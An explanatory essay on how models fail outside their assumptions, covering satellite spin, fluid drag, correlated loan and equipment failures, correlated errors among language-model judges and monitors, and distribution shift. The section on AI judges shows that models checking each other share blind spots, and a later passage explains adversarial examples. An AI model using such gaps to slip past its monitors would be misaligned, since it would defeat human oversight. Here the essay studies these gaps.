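Explorer 1, the first American satellite, went into orbit on 31 January 1958. NASA's *About Explorer 1* gives its length as 2.05 metres and its mass as 13.9 kilograms. Engineers set it spinning about its long axis at roughly 11 turns per second, which kept its four flexible whip antennas extended. They expected the axis to keep pointing the same way, but within one orbit it was sweeping around a cone, 60 degrees from the cone's centre line. The satellite ended up turning end over end.

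The theory of rigid bodies, which Leonhard Euler developed in the 1750s, gave no hint of this. A body's moment of inertia, I, measures how strongly it resists a change in its spin about a given axis, and is larger when more of the mass lies far from that axis. For a pencil, it is smallest about the lead and largest for end-over-end rotation. Suppose a rigid body spins at a rate Ω about an axis with moment of inertia I₁, and its moments about the other two main axes are I₂ and I₃. A small wobble w then obeys

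d²w/dt² = Ω² × (I₃ − I₁)(I₁ − I₂)/(I₂I₃) × w.

If I₁ lies between the other two, the factor in front of w is positive and the wobble grows exponentially. If I₁ is the largest or smallest, the factor is negative and the wobble only swings back and forth. Explorer 1 spun about its axis of smallest inertia, so by this theory its motion was stable.

Real satellites bend, and Likins (1966), in *Effects of Energy Dissipation on the Free Body Motions of Spacecraft*, explains why that matters. A wobble puts changing stresses on the structure, and internal friction turns some of the energy of rotation into heat. The angular momentum, L, stays the same, because nothing outside is twisting the satellite. For a steady spin about one of the main axes,

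rotational energy = L²/2I.

With L fixed, the energy is highest for rotation about the axis of smallest inertia and lowest for rotation about the axis of largest inertia. A rigid body cannot move from one to the other because it has no way to lose energy. A flexible body loses energy whenever it wobbles, and it keeps losing energy until it rotates about the axis of largest inertia.

Explorer 1's moment of inertia was about 75 times larger for end-over-end rotation than for rotation about its long axis, so its final motion had only 1/75 of the original rotational energy. Its rate of rotation also fell by a factor of 75, from 11 turns per second to about one turn every seven seconds. Within one orbit, the long axis had tilted to 60 degrees, which left cos²60° + (sin²60°)/75, or 26%, of the original rotational energy.

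Most of the loss came from the whip antennas. The wobble shook them at close to their natural frequency, so they swung widely and absorbed a lot of energy. The antennas and the satellite amplified each other's movements. JPL, which built the satellite, removed the whips from Explorer 3, launched in March 1958, and its axis took a week to reach the same 60 degrees. The slower change supports the explanation, but it also shows that the satellite was unstable even without the antennas, because smaller energy losses elsewhere in the structure had the same effect.

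Efroimsky (2002) concludes in *Euler, Jacobi, and Missions to Comets and Asteroids* that the rigid-body theory holds only over times short enough for energy loss to be negligible. Setting a tiny friction to zero barely changes a prediction one minute ahead. But the zero-friction limit is singular for the satellite's final motion, because any friction, however weak, eventually makes it tumble, while without friction it would spin about its long axis for ever.

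Likins adds that the energy argument is not a complete proof. He constructs idealized bodies with a few rigid parts that can move only in restricted ways, and some of them spin stably about the axis of smallest inertia even though they have friction. Real materials can deform everywhere, so he accepts the rule for real spacecraft.

Predicting how fast a satellite will tip over or settle down is harder. The simplest method treats the satellite as a rigid body that loses energy without any moving parts, which contradicts Newton's laws. For one kind of damper, a ring of liquid that reduces wobble, this method gave a settling time of 14 seconds. A later calculation that included the forces from the moving liquid gave up to 17 minutes. The simple method correctly predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its speed by a factor of up to about 70.

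At least two people had understood the instability before the launch. *Moment of Inertia*, an episode of the engineer John Lienhard's University of Houston radio series, retells a story from a lecture that Likins gave in 1985. Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford University, knew the principle from galaxies, which flatten into discs because colliding gas clouds lose energy but keep their angular momentum. He telephoned JPL to warn the engineers, but security staff would not let him speak to them. He and Owen Garriott published the argument in September 1958, more than seven months after the launch. Landon, an engineer at the electronics company RCA, had described the same kind of instability in laboratory notes in 1957, but he did not publish them and did not know about Explorer's design.

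The story of the blocked call relies on a recollection from 27 years after the event. In the history he gives in the 1966 report, Likins quotes a letter from Bracewell and credits him with predicting the effect in notes for his students, but does not mention a call. Likins also looked for an earlier published statement of the stability rule and found none, although physicists had long used the same energy argument for rotating masses of fluid.

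### Drag in a fluid without friction

The French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert met a similar problem when he tried to calculate a fluid's resistance to a moving body. He assumed the fluid had no viscosity, the internal friction that makes honey flow more slowly than water. In a 1752 treatise, he calculated that the resistance was exactly zero. He later called this a singular paradox and left it to future mathematicians to explain.

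A long round pole in a steady wind shows how the result comes about. Let U be the speed of the wind, ρ the density of the air, and θ the angle around the pole from the point that faces the wind. If the air has no viscosity and flows smoothly around the pole, its speed at the surface is 2U sin θ. Pressure falls where the speed rises, and the difference from the pressure far away is

½ρU²(1 − 4 sin²θ).

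This pressure is the same at the back of the pole as at the front, since sin²θ has the same value at θ and 180° − θ. The air therefore pushes the pole backwards at the front and forwards at the back with equal force, so the drag is zero.

The result does not depend on the pole's symmetry. If a body of any shape met drag while moving at a steady speed through still fluid, whatever keeps it moving would have to do work against the drag, and that energy would have to go somewhere. It could not turn into heat, because the fluid has no friction. It also could not go into the fluid's motion, because the flow pattern travels with the body and its energy stays constant. The drag must therefore be zero, as long as the fluid extends far in every direction and closes smoothly behind the body.

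A wind of 10 metres per second exerts a force of about 7 newtons per metre of height on a real pole 10 centimetres thick. Air has some viscosity, but so little that its direct rubbing on the pole accounts for only a few per cent of this force. Adding a small friction term to the frictionless answer would therefore leave most of the drag unexplained.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl found the missing effect and presented it to a congress of mathematicians in Heidelberg in 1904. Air touching a surface sticks to it, so its speed there is zero, whereas in the frictionless theory it slides past at full speed. Prandtl proposed that the speed rises from zero to nearly its full value within a thin boundary layer, where friction matters however small the viscosity is. Outside the layer, the frictionless theory needs no change.

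The thickness of the layer is easiest to estimate for a thin flat plate that lies parallel to the wind. Friction slows the air next to the plate, and the slowing spreads outwards. In a time T it spreads a distance of about √(νT), where ν is the kinematic viscosity, or viscosity divided by density. Air needs a time of x/U to travel a distance x along the plate, so the layer there is about √(νx/U) thick. In 1908 Prandtl's student Heinrich Blasius solved the equations for this case. He found that the air reaches 99% of its full speed at a distance of about

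δ = 5√(νx/U)

from the plate. For air, ν is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. In a wind of 10 metres per second, half a metre from the plate's front edge, the thickness is

5 × √(1.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.0043 metres,

or just over 4 millimetres. If the viscosity were a hundred times lower, the layer would be ten times thinner, but the air would still stick to the plate. The speed would then change ten times more steeply across the layer, so the friction on the plate would fall only tenfold and not a hundredfold.

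A simpler equation shows why leaving out the viscosity entirely is so different from making it small. Let y be the speed of the fluid at a distance x from a wall, and suppose that

ε(d²y/dx²) + dy/dx = 0,

with y = 0 at the wall and y = 1 at x = 1. The small number ε plays the part of the viscosity. If ε is exactly zero, the equation says only that y does not change with x, so y cannot be 0 at one end and 1 at the other. A mathematician who sets ε to zero has to give up one of the two conditions, and d'Alembert's theory gives up the one at the wall. For any positive ε, the solution meets both:

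y = (1 − e^(−x/ε))/(1 − e^(−1/ε)).

With ε = 0.01, y reaches 0.99 at x = 0.046 and is almost constant after that. Shrinking ε makes the layer near the wall thinner but never removes the jump from 0 to 1, so the limit is singular. In the equations for a fluid, as in this one, the small quantity multiplies the highest derivative, so setting it to zero changes the type of equation and the number of conditions its solutions can meet.

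The thin boundary layer can change the flow around the whole body. On the front half of a pole, the pressure falls along the surface, which speeds the air up. On the rear half the pressure rises again and slows the air down. In the frictionless theory, the air has just enough speed to reach the back. Air in the boundary layer has already lost speed to friction, so it stops sooner, and the flow breaks away from the surface, leaving a wide wake of swirling air at low pressure. Most of the drag on the pole arises because this pressure is too low to balance the pressure on the front.

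Lowering the viscosity does not bring the drag back to zero. Engineers express drag as a multiple of ½ρU² times the area that faces the wind. For a smooth round pole, experiments give a multiple of about 1 as U times the diameter divided by ν rises from 1,000 to 200,000, equivalent to a two-hundredfold drop in viscosity. Beyond that, the boundary layer becomes turbulent. It then mixes with the faster air outside, stays attached to the surface for longer and leaves a narrower wake, so the multiple falls to about 0.3. It rises again at still higher ratios. Golf balls have dimples because even dimples a fraction of a millimetre deep make the boundary layer turbulent at the speed of a drive, which cuts the drag roughly in half.

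## Failures assumed to be independent

Banks, power station operators and AI companies often need to know how likely it is that many things will fail at once. If the failures are independent, they can calculate this from the chance of a single failure. That assumption was completely wrong for the houses on a flood plain, which all flooded together, but much weaker dependence can also make the calculated probability wrong by a factor of thousands.

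### A hundred loans

Suppose a bank has made 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default in the coming year. It expects five defaults. If the defaults are independent, the chance of more than 15 is about 4 in 100,000.

Borrowers live in the same economy, however, and a recession hurts many of them at once. A common way to include this is the one-factor Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities into a joint one, and "Gaussian" refers to the bell curve, or normal distribution. The model gives each borrower a score X for financial health:

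X = √ρM + √(1−ρ)Z.

M is the state of the economy, which is the same for every borrower, and Z is the borrower's own luck. M and all the Zs are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so X has the same distribution. A borrower defaults if X falls below −1.645, which happens 5% of the time. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.

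For a given state of the economy, the defaults are independent again, and each has the chance

p(M) = Φ((−1.645 − √ρM)/√(1−ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the same normal distribution falls below x. With ρ = 0.3, a loan has a 2.5% chance of default in an average year (M = 0) and a 26% chance in a year so bad that it comes about once in 44 (M = −2). In a large pool, the share of loans that default is close to p(M), so more than 15% default whenever M is below −1.42. The chance of that is about 8 in 100, roughly 2,000 times higher than for independent loans. Even with ρ = 0.1, it is about 2 in 100.

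The dependence is hard to see in the loans themselves. With ρ = 0.3, the bank still expects five defaults, and the chance that two particular loans both default rises only from 0.25% to 0.7%. The correlation between defaults is about 0.1, compared with 0.3 between the scores.

### Packages of mortgage debt

Banks used this model for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells investors claims on the pool in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only when the tranches below it have nothing left. Suppose the top tranche of the 100-loan pool loses money only if more than 15 loans default. That would happen about once in 27,000 years if the loans were independent, but once in 13 years with ρ = 0.3. The choice of ρ determines how much of a pool a bank can sell as safe.

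*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) credits Oldrich Vasicek with the first Gaussian copula model in finance. David X. Li later introduced explicit copula functions, an idea he borrowed from actuarial science.

The most damaging CDOs were made from other packages. Banks first pooled mortgages, many of them subprime (loans to borrowers with weak credit records), and sold tranches of those pools. They then pooled the middle tranches and divided the new pools into tranches again. Credit rating agencies had one group of analysts for the mortgage packages and another for CDOs, and the CDO group treated the mortgage tranches much like company bonds. As MacKenzie and Spears describe in a companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2014), Standard & Poor's released rating software in November 2001 that set the correlation between securities backed by the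 same type of mortgage at 0.3, the same figure it used for companies in the same industry.

The comparison with companies was misleading. One company can fail because of a bad product or a dishonest manager, and pooling many companies reduces that risk. A mortgage tranche already depends on thousands of borrowers, so most of their individual bad luck has averaged out. The main remaining risk is a nationwide fall in house prices, which affects all the tranches together. In about 2006, some specialists at one rating agency traced the risk back to the mortgages and found a correlation of around 0.8. They were not responsible for rating these CDOs and never wrote the result up. If each security in a large pool has a 5% chance of default, the chance that more than half default is about 1 in 750 with a correlation of 0.3 and 1 in 30 with a correlation of 0.8.

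The table compares the default rates in Standard & Poor's software with what happened to subprime mortgage securities issued from 2005 to 2007.

| Rating | Three-year default rate assumed in June 2006 | Share in default by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% |

The table gives default rates for single securities, so its errors did not come from the 0.3. The agencies had estimated the rates from years in which house prices almost always rose. But dependence still matters, because a BBB tranche of a mortgage pool defaults only when many of the mortgages default together. The CDOs built from such tranches cost Citigroup $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

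### Whether the formula was to blame

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) made the popular case against Li's copula formula. In Salmon's account, bankers reduced a complicated and unstable relationship to one constant number, estimated it with data from a housing boom, and ignored experts who had warned them. One expert, the Stanford finance professor Darrell Duffie, repeatedly told investment banks that the copula was unsuitable for managing risk.

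MacKenzie and Spears reply that the people who used the model knew its faults. They drew on 114 interviews, some from before the crisis, when nobody yet had a reason to shift blame. Of the five modellers who gave their opinion of the copula then, four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it but admitted that it underestimates extreme events.

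The modellers could also see that no single ρ fitted the market prices of all the tranches. A pool of loans should have one ρ, whichever tranche an investor buys, but to match those prices traders always had to use a higher ρ for the top tranche than for the middle ones. Similarly, the supposedly constant slope of O'Hagan's machine changed with the range of measurements.

Banks kept the model because of how they paid and supervised their traders. A deal might last ten years, but traders wanted all its expected profit to count towards this year's bonus. Accountants and auditors allowed this only if they trusted the valuation, so they wanted it to come from the model everyone else used. One modeller called the copula "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. Risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trader had protected the bank against losses. A trader with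 a better model would have looked reckless to them, and could have lost money for years while other banks kept setting prices with the old one.

MacKenzie and Spears also found that these trading desks' losses were large but did not bring down their banks. The fatal losses came from the mortgage CDOs. They blame those losses on the split between the two groups of analysts, default rates estimated in good times, and the assumption that mortgage securities were only modestly correlated. On this account, the assumption about dependence contributed to the fatal losses, although Li and most of the modellers were not to blame.

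### Backup systems that fail together

Nuclear engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. If a safety pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two such pumps will both fail once in a million, provided their failures are independent. But the pumps may come from the same factory, stand in the same room and depend on the same mechanic. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components.

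In 1975 Karl Fleming, an engineer at the company General Atomic, proposed a simple way to include such events. Let p be the chance that one component fails, and β the fraction of its failures that come from a cause it shares with its backup. The chance that both fail is then about

βp + ((1−β)p)².

The first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidences. For p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, a plausible value for identical equipment, the sum is 0.0001 + 0.0000008, or about 1 in 10,000. Assuming independence made the estimate about 100 times too low. A third identical pump would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. To make the system much more reliable, the engineers have to reduce β, for instance by buying a different type of pump or putting it in another building.

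On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid, and twelve emergency diesel generators took over. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site, and only one of the twelve kept working. If each generator had failed independently with a chance of 1 in 100, the chance of losing eleven would have been about 1 in 10²¹. Some of the generators were cooled by air instead of seawater, and two of those stayed above the water. They still couldn't supply power, because the flood had reached the electrical panels that connected them to the plant. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down.

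### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI developers use language models, the systems behind chatbots, to check one another. One model may grade another's answers, select its training data or monitor it for harmful behaviour. Like a backup pump, the second model helps only if it does not fail at the same moments as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

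p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is now the correlation between the errors themselves. With error rates of 10% and 5%, both models accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, and 2.5% if ρ = 0.3. The most they can both accept is 5%, when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the better one. If both have the same small error rate p, the formula gives roughly ρp, so ρ does the same work as Fleming's β.

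Several groups have measured how much the errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models that give the correct answer would all be marked wrong for the same choice.

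The overlap can be even larger in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier research, which used different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

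### Panels of AI judges

Developers often ask several models for a verdict and take the majority. If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Correlation removes much of this benefit. Statisticians summarize the loss as an effective number of votes,

n/(1 + (n−1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors.

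*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers could judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people was taken as the right answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

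Sentences like these can be ambiguous, so a model may reasonably disagree with the majority of people. But even on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a different task, choosing the better of two answers, they were equivalent to 2.0.

Newer and more accurate models still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

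Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activity of 15 models. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation.

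Hossain and colleagues made their panel more independent by adding five weaker models to six leading ones. The added models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8 judges, and its accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%. Weak judges may make different mistakes from strong ones, but they also make more mistakes. On the questions about Colombian law, a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model was right 90.5% of the time, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

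Measuring the correlation makes it possible to predict a panel's accuracy quite well. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports this for juries made up of repeated votes. On one test set, predictions of the jury's accuracy that assumed independence were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation.

The chance that every model fails at once is harder to predict. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applied the one-factor Gaussian copula to 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. From the correlations between pairs of models, the copula predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of the problems, but all 67 actually failed on 5.2%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. The copula was accurate for two models, and its error grew as Chen added more.

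Chen's explanation is that a few problems defeat every model. Suppose this is true of a fraction π of problems, and that on the rest each model fails independently with chance q. Then all m models fail together with chance

π + (1−π)qᵐ.

As m grows, the second term vanishes and π remains. In a Gaussian copula with ρ below 1, the chance that all the models fail keeps shrinking towards zero. Two groups of models can have the same correlations between pairs and still differ in how often all their models fail together, so that rate can't be calculated from pairs alone.

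The form of the question also affects how often models fail together. When Chen gave models 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model got each question right, perhaps by guessing. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. A developer who wants to know how often every checker will miss the same error therefore has to count these shared failures on tasks that resemble the real ones. That takes a lot of data, because shared failures are rare. Chen's 5.2% rests on only 17 of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

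## Training data assumed to match the data met in use

Even when a model's errors are independent, its test score can be misleading if the test data come from a different distribution than the data it is used on. Developers want to know the model's true error rate, meaning the rate over everything it could be used on. They usually estimate this by setting aside a random part of their labelled data, training the model on the rest, and measuring its error rate on the held-out part.

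The i.i.d. assumption connects the two rates. Suppose the n held-out examples are i.i.d. draws from the distribution that the model will meet, and nobody used them to build or choose the model. The chance that the two error rates differ by more than ε is then at most

2e^(−2nε²),

a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For a difference of two percentage points (ε = 0.02), this limit is 90% with 1,000 examples, which is nearly useless, but only 0.07% with 10,000. It holds for any model, however complicated, and the developer does not need to understand how the model works. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about the model's average performance on future data from the same distribution.

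Statistical guarantees about a model's error rate apply only to data from the distribution it was trained and tested on. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) divides the gap between a model's error rates on an old test and a new one into three parts: the effect of developers tuning their models to the old test, random sampling error, and the difference between the two distributions. Larger tests reduce only the sampling error. With a million examples, a developer would know the error rate on the old distribution to within about 0.2 percentage points, but would still not know the rate on the new one.

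### A rebuilt ImageNet test

Recht and colleagues tested the assumption under conditions that favoured it. Researchers had used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compare image classifiers for almost ten years. Recht's team built a second test set by repeating the original process. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new set had 10,000 images, so the sampling error was at most about one percentage point.

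Every classifier did worse on the new test, typically by 11 to 14 points. The classifier that scored best on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Tuning to the old test was an unlikely cause. It should have inflated the newest models' scores most, but the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. The team suspected small differences in how the workers had selected the images. When they chose only the images that workers most often matched to the label, accuracy rose to two points above that on the old test.

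Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later explained most of the drop. Recht's team had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who accepted the label, but had asked only about ten workers per image. With so few ratings, some hard images scored high by luck. When Engstrom's team asked 40 workers about each image, the average share was 85% for the old images and 81% for the new. Correcting for this left 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop unexplained.

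The classifiers were therefore less fragile than they first appeared. But although a careful team had tried to remove differences between the images, one they hadn't noticed lowered accuracy by about eight points, far more than sampling error could explain.

The stable ranking helps anyone who only needs to pick the better of two models, but it has exceptions. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes image datasets in which, once enough of the training labels are wrong, the models with higher test scores do worse after a shift than those with lower scores.

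### Shortcut learning

Much larger failures occur when a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer only in the training data. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this shortcut learning and argued that it underlies many of deep learning's problems. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin cancer classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around moles they thought were cancerous.

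Suppose a developer has photographs of 2,000 cancerous and 2,000 harmless moles. Doctors have marked 95% of the cancerous moles and 5% of the harmless ones. Appearance is a weaker clue, since 85% of the cancerous moles and 15% of the harmless ones look suspicious. If the two clues are unrelated within each group, the photographs divide as follows.

| Ink | Appearance | Cancerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
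| Yes | Suspicious | 1,615 | 15 |
| Yes | Normal | 285 | 85 |
| No | Suspicious | 85 | 285 |
| No | Normal | 15 | 1,615 |

The best guess for each row is the diagnosis with the larger number, and that guess depends only on the ink. A model that guesses this way is right 95% of the time, while a model that uses only the appearance is right 85% of the time. A held-out test gives the same figures, so the developer chooses the first model and puts it into a phone app for people who have not yet seen a doctor. None of their moles has ink around it, so the model classifies them all as harmless and misses every cancer, while the rejected model would have found 85% of them.

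More photographs from the same clinics would not have helped, because using the ink is the best policy for that distribution. But models also learn shortcuts that they do not need. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, showed that even simple linear classifiers do this on easy tasks where one would expect them to succeed. They traced this to geometric and statistical imbalances that the misleading feature creates in the training data.

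### Equal scores and different behaviour

Suppose the mole's appearance also predicted the diagnosis correctly 95% of the time. A model that used only the ink and a model that used only the appearance would get the same test score, and nothing in the data would favour either. D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that score equally well on held-out data. An arbitrary detail may determine which of these models the developer gets.

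They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic, in which each infected person passes on the disease at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate

β − 1/D.

Early case counts determine only the difference β − 1/D. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.7 and D = 2, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first version and less than 5% in the second. Unlike O'Hagan's straight line, this model has exactly the right structure, yet fitting it to early case counts still gives a useless forecast of the peak. Epidemiologists solve the problem by using other data, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

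D'Amour's team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated images. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, first trained on 300 million other images, averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, but their scores still varied about nine times as much as on the ordinary test.

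The team found the same problem in a medical system that detects eye disease in diabetics from photographs of the retina. Ten versions that differed only in their random starting point performed similarly on familiar cameras but differently on a type of camera missing from the training data. Only 287 photographs came from that type of camera, but sampling error alone would produce such an increase in the spread of their results less than 1% of the time.

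### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

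Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis.

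The patients had changed, and so had the definition of sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores from after a clinician intervened. The researchers did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis. Epic had measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors had recognized, but hospitals wanted it to find cases that doctors had not yet noticed.

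The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Like the ink around a mole, an order for antibiotics shows that a doctor already suspects something.

Epic replied by recommending a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses to reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. This does not answer the main criticism, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would make the model miss even more cases.

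In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four systems had made the local adjustment, so the study did not measure how well the new version works without it.

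Even after the adjustment, the same score meant different things at different health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert had sepsis. More than 100 organizations were still using the old version in August 2025.

### Inputs chosen to cause errors

An i.i.d. test measures how often a model fails on random inputs, which is a poor guide to how easily someone can find an input that makes it fail. If a model is wrong on one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely notice, but an attacker who finds such an input can trigger the error every time. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to cause such an error, often with changes too small for a person to see.

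Geometry explains why tests with random noise miss these inputs. An image classifier treats an image as a point in a space with d dimensions, one for each number in the image. Suppose the classifier separates cats from dogs with a flat boundary, and a picture of a cat lies a distance r from it. An attacker who knows the boundary can reach it with a change of size r by moving the picture straight towards it. A random change of size R is mostly parallel to the boundary and moves the picture only about R/√d towards or away from it. Random noise therefore has to be about √d times larger than the attacker's change to have much chance of causing an error.

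A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 dimensions, and the square root of that is about 388. If the colour values run from 0 to 1 and r = 1, the attacker has to change a typical value by 1/388, or 0.0026, which is less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Random noise would have to change a typical value by about 1, the whole range from black to white. A classifier can therefore pass every test with visible random noise and still fail on a change too small to see.

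*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the theory to the curved boundaries of real classifiers. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, found that similar formulas accurately predict how much random noise modern image classifiers can tolerate.

Two models with the same test score can also have different weak points. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simple neural network mathematically and found that a small shift chosen to harm one trained network tripled its error but barely affected another with the same test error. Training a model to resist adversarial changes does not guarantee that it will resist ordinary shifts. Recht's team also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a collection of smaller images, and found that a model trained this way lost about as much accuracy as other models with similar scores.

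### Models trained on very broad data

Many of these failures involve models with narrow training data. One might object that very little is new to today's large models, since they train on a substantial part of the internet. A model trained on sketches, snowy scenes and photos from bad cameras doesn't have to generalize to them.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this reply. CLIP is a model that learns from images and their captions, and it classifies drawings and paintings much better than older models do. The team trained one copy on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random images from the web, of which roughly 8% to 14% were drawings, paintings and similar pictures. Both did about equally well on photographs. On drawings and paintings, the copy trained only on photographs scored 17.8% and the other scored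 39.6%. The relative gap stayed about the same for training sets of between 4 million and 57 million images.

CLIP seemed able to cope with a new style largely because its training data already included that style. The reply is therefore right about cases that the training data cover, even thinly, since a fairly small number of drawings was enough once the model had trained on many photographs. A larger dataset of the usual kind helps much less with cases that the data leave out. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports a similar result, in which more varied training data helped a lot but did not close the gap to a model trained on examples like the test cases.

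*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its training data, yet fail when users have different goals or adapt their prompts to its answers. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) concludes that extensive training data help language models, but that performance can drop abruptly after a severe shift, such as a switch to another language or highly specialized jargon.

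The size of the remaining problem varies. *OODBench* (2026) found that all the vision-language models tested scored significantly lower on unusual images than on ordinary ones. The losses were small in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tested pretrained models that make predictions from tables of data. Those trained on real tables had the largest average drop in AUC, about 0.02.

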